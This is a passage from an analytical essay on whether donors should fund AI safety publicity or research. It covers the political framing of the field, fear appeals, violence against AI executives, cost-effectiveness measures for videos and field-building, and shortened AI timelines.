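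Opponents of AI regulation are already trying to label AI safety as political. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (Foundation for Freedom Online, 2026) calls the field's experts a partisan class that only claims to be neutral, and compares them to the people it accuses of censoring social media. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to build public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

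A few donors fund much of the field, so such accusations are easy to make. But people who fear the same danger naturally fund many of the same groups, and publicly asking for a law is ordinary politics. The articles show how opponents want voters to see the movement, but they provide little evidence of whether voters agree.

So far, concern about AI has not split along party lines. In a 2025 Pew survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it. The parties differed more on regulation, with 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusting the United States to regulate AI effectively. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026, Republicans were also less critical than other voters of how the administration was handling the risks. Some of these differences probably reflect opinions of Trump. Asking members of each party the same question about AI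 before and after the attacks of September would give better evidence of whether people are accepting the label.

Political spending on AI has so far been less partisan than one might expect. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which favours AI safeguards and is led by a former Republican congressman and a former Democratic one. Both groups set up separate committees for Republican and Democratic candidates. Much of the fight over AI was therefore within each party, which gives voters less reason to associate either side with a party.

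Some of the advertisements didn't mention AI policy. One of Leading the Future's committees attacked Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, over work that his former employer Palantir did for immigration enforcement. Such advertisements teach voters nothing about AI, but other politicians may conclude from them that regulating AI attracts well-funded opponents. The November results made this threat less frightening, because groups on Leading the Future's side struggled to win despite their spending. The results could also encourage Democrats, who gained from anger about data centres, to claim AI as their own issue, which might polarise it more than the industry's spending did.

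Any campaign for a law runs some risk of polarisation, since opponents can give it an unwelcome label. Campaigners can reduce that risk by choosing carefully who speaks and what else they ask for. A group that puts AI safety in the same leaflet as immigration or taxes gives people who disagree with it on those issues a reason to stop reading. The dial tests from summer 2026 also suggest that a real incident may persuade conservatives better than quotations from technology executives.

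### Losing credibility or hope

Serazio begins by describing a wave of alarm about AI that seems to be from September 2026, then reveals that it happened in 2023. Readers may conclude that because nothing terrible followed the 2023 warnings, the new ones are wrong too.

A few years without a catastrophe should only slightly lower a careful listener's belief in AI risk. Suppose the listener thinks AI is equally likely to pose a 5% risk of catastrophe every year or no risk at all. The chance of getting through three years safely is 0.95³, or about 86%, if the risk is real, and 100% if it is not. After three safe years, the listener's belief that the risk is real should fall only from 50% to about 46% (0.86 ÷ 1.86). If the warning had been that catastrophe was certain within three years, belief in it should fall to zero.

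Warnings with a date are the most likely to damage a campaign's credibility. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. If that doesn't happen, the warning won't have been disproved, but many people will forget the "could" and think it was wrong.

People seem to respond less to tornado warnings after false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in places where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. People in those places had seen several warnings prove false, but a warning about extinction can't be tested in this way. There is also no sign yet that the public has stopped listening to warnings about AI, as worry about losing control of it has stayed about the same since 2023.

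Alarm might instead convince people that nothing can be done. Much of the evidence comes from research on climate change. In experiments that Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published in 2011, participants read articles about global warming that gave the same facts but ended either with terrible consequences or with possible solutions. People who believed strongly that the world is just became more sceptical of global warming after reading the frightening version. The experiments were small, with 97 students in the first, so they are better evidence that this can happen than that it usually does.

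A far larger study, by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues in 2024, tested 11 short interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Frightening information increased people's willingness to share a message on social media more than any other intervention, but it reduced the effort they put into a dull task that paid for planting real trees. None of the 11 interventions increased that effort, so the result isn't unique to fear. The study suggests that campaigners shouldn't treat shares as a measure of what people will do.

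Fear doesn't generally paralyse people. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, many of them from studies of health, with more than 27,000 participants in total, and found that frightening messages usually moved attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction. The messages worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger, and the researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired.

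AI is a harder case than smoking because voters have no equivalent of quitting. They can't, for example, stop a data centre in another country. Helplessness might explain why so few of the people who expect extinction treat AI as a top political issue, though there are many other possible explanations. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing how people respond to a warning about AI alone and to the same warning with something useful to do. The health research gives campaigners a good reason to include a realistic action. It also counts against telling audiences that everyone will almost certainly die, since this makes any action seem pointless.

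### Violence

The most serious worry is that somebody will hear that a few companies are about to kill everyone, decide that lawful protest has failed, and attack the people in charge as self-defence.

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had earlier allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing the following April, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman 2026). Stop AI wrote that it had removed him in 2025.

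On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, hurting nobody. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old man from Texas of the attack and of threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside. They say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty to charges that include attempted murder, and his lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, July 2026). Altman's home was attacked again, with gunfire, within three days, but only the first attack is known to have been connected with hatred of AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels*, 2026).

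Some of the violence is not about extinction. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The Soufan Center (2026) treats both attacks as signs that violent talk online has turned into the targeting of individuals, whereas earlier protesters mostly did things like put traffic cones on driverless cars. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, sees the attack on Altman's home as another step in an escalation that had been going on quietly for years.

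Threats are rising too, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026). But some threats have little to do with beliefs about AI. Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) describes a man who became frustrated with Claude's answers and told it, apparently as a joke, that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters.

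The San Francisco case is the strongest evidence linking violence to warnings about extinction. Investigators found writings in which the accused man warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these campaigns, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even if nobody calls for violence. If the prosecutors are right, his fears probably influenced whom he attacked. But they don't explain why he attacked anyone, since many other people expect extinction and almost none of them become violent. Psychosis may better explain that, if his lawyer is right.

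Survey evidence is also hard to interpret. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) quotes a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. Fear might lead people to support violence, but people who already feel threatened by society might also be more likely to fear technology. Very few people who support violence in a survey ever commit it. UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* lists a study that found support for political violence in general was lower in mid-2026, so that support has not risen along with worry about AI.

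Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, gives a different explanation in the Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Sentinel* (2026). He argues that past campaigns against new technologies turned violent when people felt real harm and believed they had no legitimate way to remedy it. With AI, it is often unclear who made a harmful decision, so angry people may turn on someone visible, such as a chief executive or a local councillor. He bases this theory on historical comparisons and doesn't claim to predict attacks. He warns that treating AI's critics as extremists would probably make violence more likely.

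If he is right, the companies' own publicity can also do harm. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) think that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. That message would remain even if campaigners stopped talking about extinction.

The campaign groups immediately condemned the attack on Altman's home. Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called it "utterly indefensible". The accused man had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), none of the messages explicitly called for violence, moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one, and he never had a role in the organisation. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking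 about violence would get him banned. Members told him it would, and he stopped posting.

PauseAI argues that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would be alone, with nobody urging restraint. This is plausible and fits Veilleux-Lepage's theory, but it is hard to test because the people a movement calms down don't appear in the news. In the San Francisco case, two groups had told the accused man that violence was unacceptable, and if he is guilty, that wasn't enough to stop him.

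The risk comes mainly from language that names villains, treats death as certain and dismisses every lawful remedy. Campaigners can describe the danger of extinction without such language. They also need to be precise when they discuss the use of force. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He meant that states should enforce an international agreement, not that individuals should attack anyone, but a careless or disturbed reader could miss the difference.

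Funders can also discourage such language. According to Manifund, the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process said in 2026 that it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. The rule against advocating violence is clear and easy to defend, but the rule about inflaming debate is much vaguer, because an accurate warning about extinction will upset people however carefully it is worded. Applicants would find that rule easier to follow if the company published examples of what it would refuse.

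## Comparing money spent on publicity with money spent on research

A donor who thinks publicity and research could each help or backfire still has to decide which should get the next $1 million. In global health, the charity evaluator GiveWell publishes estimates of what different charities spend to save a life. Nobody publishes similar estimates for AI safety. A comment in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* suggests that large funders have little reason to publish their own analyses, since they will get their money either way and publishing would only expose them to criticism. The nearest substitutes are one measure for videos and another for programmes that draw people into research.

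### Minutes of attention per dollar

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, estimated how much attention video makers get for their money. Chen works at Manifund, which had already funded some AI safety videos and was considering funding more. The formula is:

adjusted minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) / cost

Qa is the value of the audience. It is 1 for a random person and could be a billion for an audience of only the American president. Qf measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a long-established YouTuber on AI safety. Qm measures how far the donor agrees with the message, from −1 to 1. The cost includes the value of unpaid work, and any advertising income reduces it.

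For Miles's own channel, they multiplied each video's views by its length and assumed that people watched a third of each video on average, which gave 31.6 million minutes. They put the cost at $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years, so each dollar bought 31.6 minutes. They set Qa at 12, because nearly everyone they asked named Miles first and a few credited him with their careers. They set the other two factors at 1, so the score is 31.6 × 12, or about 379 adjusted minutes per dollar.

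Abramovitch and Chen concluded that good channels produce roughly 150 to 300 minutes of viewing per dollar, after adjusting for audience. A 30-second advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl would have cost $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, which is about 8 raw minutes per dollar, or about 24 with the audience factor of 3 that they suggest for American viewers. Miles's channel produces only about four times as many raw minutes per dollar as the advertisement, and the rest of its lead comes from the judgement that one of his viewers is worth 12 random people. That could be right, since a student who might become a researcher matters more than most viewers. But most of the 50 or so people they asked about YouTubers were at social events in San Francisco, where fans of AI safety videos are easy to find.

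The other inputs were also questionable. Miles replied that his channel's total was 46.4 million minutes, that his videos for another channel added about 97 million, and that he had received only about $300,000 in grants. By his calculation, the estimate was 12 to 15 times too low, although the grant total leaves out the unpaid time that the measure is supposed to count.

Michaël Trazzi, who posts short clips on TikTok, found a bigger error. When he corrected the viewing time for his clips and lowered the cost figure from $24,000 to $8,000, his score rose from 18 minutes per dollar to 389. Counting the weeks he worked before his grant brings it down to about 160. These scores use raw minutes, before any adjustment for quality, and the quality factors are just as disputed. Abramovitch and Chen gave his clips a combined factor of 0.1, while he argued for 1. A donor could therefore score the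 same account at 16 or 389, depending on which assumptions the donor finds more reasonable.

People have used the numbers despite these problems. Mox, a venue in San Francisco, cited a figure of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar to promote a paid three-month fellowship for 20 new video makers. But that figure is an average for established channels and leaves out the ones that failed, so it is a poor guide to how beginners will do. Abramovitch and Chen acknowledge that they measured the average return on past spending, whereas a donor needs to know the return on the next dollar.

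### Watching and acting

A more basic objection is that minutes watched don't measure whether viewers go on to act, such as by writing a letter or changing careers. One commenter compared the measure to counting bednets handed out instead of malaria cases prevented.

The YouTuber Siliconversations spent a whole video urging viewers to email their representatives about AI. It got about 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. A polished video by the channel Rational Animations, made with ControlAI, got 1.4 million views but reportedly produced fewer emails. The second video would rank far higher by minutes watched. The number of emails is also an imperfect measure, because emails may not lead to laws and many of the senders may have been worried about AI already.

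The measure also treats every minute as equally valuable. An hour-long video watched by four million people (240 million minutes) therefore scores higher than a two-minute video watched by 100 million (200 million minutes), although the short video reaches 25 times as many people and viewers probably learn more from the first minute than the sixtieth. A donor who wants to introduce the subject to strangers might prefer the short video, but the long one is probably better for persuading people to change careers, since few people do that because of a short clip.

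The Existential Risk Observatory estimates how many people its articles have persuaded. It multiplies their readership by 22%, the average share of readers in its surveys who changed their minds and still held the new view later, and gets about 1.8 million people. This is closer to what a campaigner wants to know. But the readership figure comes mostly from circulation, and many people who buy a newspaper never read a given article.

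### Years of research per dollar

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) uses a different unit, the quality-adjusted research year. One such year is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Work counts for more if the researcher is more able or the topic is more relevant, and for less if it is done later, partly because the researcher may have left AI by then. A programme's benefit is the number of adjusted years expected with it minus the number expected without it.

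In the simplest example, a programme spends $100,000 on 100 researchers who each have a 60-year career ahead. Afterwards each has a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. The programme gains 100 × 60 × 0.01 = 60 adjusted years, or 600 per $1 million. The full model gives these results:

| What the money pays for | Cost | Adjusted years gained | Per $1 million |
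|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting hidden faults in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The scientist produces 84 adjusted years in one calendar year because the model treats both the scientist's ability and the topic as ten times better than the standard.

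Taken literally, the table's estimates make a party 170 times as cost-effective as funding a scientist. The party cost about $15 a guest, many of the guests were professors, and the model counts each professor as ten scientists. The model also assumes that guests will shift their research very slightly towards safety for years afterwards. The Center for AI Safety, which was assessing its own programmes, asked practitioners to estimate this shift, but nobody measured it. The Center says that different plausible views about which topics matter could change a result more than a thousandfold. It also warns that social events don't scale, so nobody could spend $1 million on them and get the same cost-effectiveness.

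The model makes research 20% less valuable for each year of delay, because early researchers have more influence on the direction of a young field. At that rate, a year of research eight years from now is worth about a sixth of one today (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). Amodei has argued that the AI systems of 2023, the year the model came out, were too weak to learn much from. If he is right, a year of research in 2026 is worth more than one in 2023, and the model should have raised the value of research over those three years instead of lowering it.

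### What it would take to compare them

For $1 million, a donor could get 150 to 300 million adjusted minutes of attention or 170 adjusted years of work from talented scientists. These are different units, so comparing them requires estimates of how much viewing it takes to change a law, how much that law would lower the risk, and how much each research year would lower it. The research measure also gives no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, so a campaign that won a treaty could score zero on that measure.

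One way to compare publicity with research funding is to count the researchers that publicity recruits. Among the people asked about YouTubers, three said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. If each of them does ten adjusted years of research that would not otherwise have happened, Miles's channel would have added 30 such years for its estimated $1 million, about the same as spending that money on PhD students. The true number could be much higher, since only about 50 people were asked, or lower, since some of the three might have found the field anyway. This estimate covers only recruitment, so any effect on voters would be additional.

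Another approach is to ask experienced people how much they value each. Scott Alexander's *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (2024) collected 50 usable answers from blog readers with experience in alignment, some of them grantmakers. They valued everything relative to one additional researcher graduating from a programme such as MATS. The median respondent considered such a researcher as valuable as $125,000 given to a good grantmaker. The medians also imply that a typical AI journalist was worth 1.2 researchers and a good video explainer about two.

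A five-point improvement in American AI policy is worth 32.5 video explainers, or about $8.1 million, by the same medians. One commenter found this absurdly low for a government that can make binding rules for all the leading labs. Another thought the explainers might well be worth more than the improvement, because the government's competence was so low that a 5% improvement would be easy. They were partly arguing about what "5%" meant. The definition matters a great deal, because a donor who valued better policy ten times as highly would also have to value any publicity that brought it about ten times as highly.

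### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows what a donor has to believe for publicity to be the better choice. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that $10 million of research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, and that a law slowing AI development would lower it by 2 points. The same $10 million spent on publicity raises the chance of the law passing by p. Publicity then wins if:

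p × 2 points > 0.01 points

So the campaign has to raise the chance that the law passes by more than half a percentage point. The next table shows how this threshold changes with the other two assumptions.

| Fall in risk from $10 million of research | Law lowers risk by 0.5 points | By 2 points | By 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 points | 0.2 points | 0.05 points | 0.02 points |
| 0.01 points | 2 points | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
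| 0.1 points | 20 points | 5 points | 2 points |

People who think alignment research is making no progress also tend to value a slowdown highly, which puts them near the top right. For them, a campaign is worth funding even if its chance of success is tiny. A donor near the bottom left, who is optimistic about research and sceptical of the law, would need the campaign to raise the chance of passage by 20 percentage points, and it is hard to imagine a $10 million campaign doing that.

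For everyone in between, the answer depends on how much a campaign changes the chance that a law passes, and there is less evidence on this than on any other part of the comparison. The persuasion experiments measured only what people believed. The AI industry's poor return on its midterm spending suggests that $10 million might not buy much influence over Congress, although the industry was promoting an unpopular position.

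A campaign can also make a law less likely to pass, for instance by making the subject partisan. If it has a 70% chance of raising the law's chance of passing by 1 percentage point and a 30% chance of lowering it by half a point, the expected gain is 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 points, just above the threshold of 0.5. Research can also do harm by speeding up capabilities, and a donor should subtract that harm from the benefit of research before comparing the two.

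### If there is little time left

Both measures assume that the work has time to produce results. On 5 November 2026, the evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its main finding is that the capabilities of Anthropic's models are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the increase probably comes from AI doing AI research.

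Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the evidence could be read in more than one way.

Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier. They write for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company would rather have such an AI and no human researchers than the world's best human team and no AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

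Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report was the biggest reason for the change, so a donor should not count the estimate and the forecast as two independent warnings. They also tried several other methods. Extrapolating from how much Anthropic's staff say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, and extrapolating from the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. The group's dates have moved quickly before. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved in about three months from late 2029 to mid-2028.

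If the forecast is roughly right, slow research loses much of its value. A PhD student who starts next autumn would have barely begun by the end of 2027. Faster projects, such as monitoring today's agents or building the tools inspectors would need to verify an agreement, lose less. A government can also make rules within months when it wants to, so Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

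But this is an argument for policy, and only some kinds of publicity can influence policy that quickly. A new Congress has just been elected, and President Trump can veto its laws until January 2029. A campaign that slowly changes public opinion and then replaces politicians would finish too late. A campaign aimed at people already in office might still be in time, and so might one that prepares the public for the next serious accident.

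A donor who is unsure when the decisive period will come can still reasonably fund slow research. Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that it is equally likely to come in one year or in ten. A project that needs five years then has an even chance of finishing in time, so it is the better choice if it would achieve more than twice as much as a quick one.

### How each makes the other more valuable

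The break-even calculation treated research and publicity as alternatives, but a slowdown is worth much more if researchers use the time. Suppose the whole field lowers the risk by half a point for each year it works. In a two-year slowdown, it could remove another full point, or two points if donors had doubled its output beforehand. A slowdown also makes research funding more valuable. If it extends the time left from one year to three, the gain from doubling the field's output rises from half a point to one and a half.

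Even without research, a slowdown might have other benefits, such as giving governments time to write rules. But it could help less than this example suggests if the labs used the delay to prepare to race faster afterwards.

Research also gives campaigners evidence to publicize. General news outlets covered METR's assessment the day it came out, in reports such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The assessment cost the campaigners nothing, and a measurement by people with access to internal data is harder to dismiss than a campaigner's opinion.

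But that access depended on Anthropic's cooperation. A group that also ran advertisements calling for Anthropic to be shut down would probably find it harder to get access, and readers would have more reason to doubt its numbers. This is a good argument for keeping publicity and research in separate organisations, even if the same donor pays for both.

Publicity can also protect research. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, granted $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work to defend Britain's existing AI safety institutions. The reasoning was that rebuilding them later would cost far more. Losing a government institute could set research back more than a research grant of that size could advance it.

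### Research first, publicity first or a mix

The case for funding research first is that its results last. A method for detecting deception in a model remains useful whoever wins the next election, and a lab can adopt it without waiting for a law. Other researchers can also test whether the method works, while people running a campaign may never find out whether it changed anything. Amodei's belief that current models are finally worth studying strengthens this case. But the case depends on labs adopting what researchers find, even when it slows them down, and on researchers having enough time to find it.

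People who would put publicity first doubt one or both of those conditions. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If so, stopping or delaying its development comes before anything else. Another argument for publicity is that it is neglected. In a report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, Michael Dickens reviewed 34 areas of interest and 77 organisations and concluded that policy advocacy and communication were neglected. Since returns diminish as a field grows, the next dollar may achieve more there than in research. But advocacy includes quiet work on the wording of bills, so neglect of the whole category doesn't show that cinema advertisements are underfunded.

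In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser attributes most of the concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. His examples include export controls on chips, the labs' safety policies and some technical research. He adds that writing about AI risk had influenced many of these people years earlier, and that public argument may be necessary but is "far from sufficient". This favours a mix of spending in which publicity is a fairly small part. However, his examples come from a period when few politicians cared about AI, so they may understate what public pressure could do now.

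The field as a whole can fund a mix of publicity and research without every donor splitting every gift. Coefficient Giving has good reason to fund both, because it spends so much that it would run into diminishing returns if it backed only one. A donor with $50,000 gives too little to change the returns on either, and can give all of it to whichever one the large funders have left shorter of money. If that is publicity, the donor might pay for a study of whether viewers do anything a month later, since a better estimate would help other donors choose.
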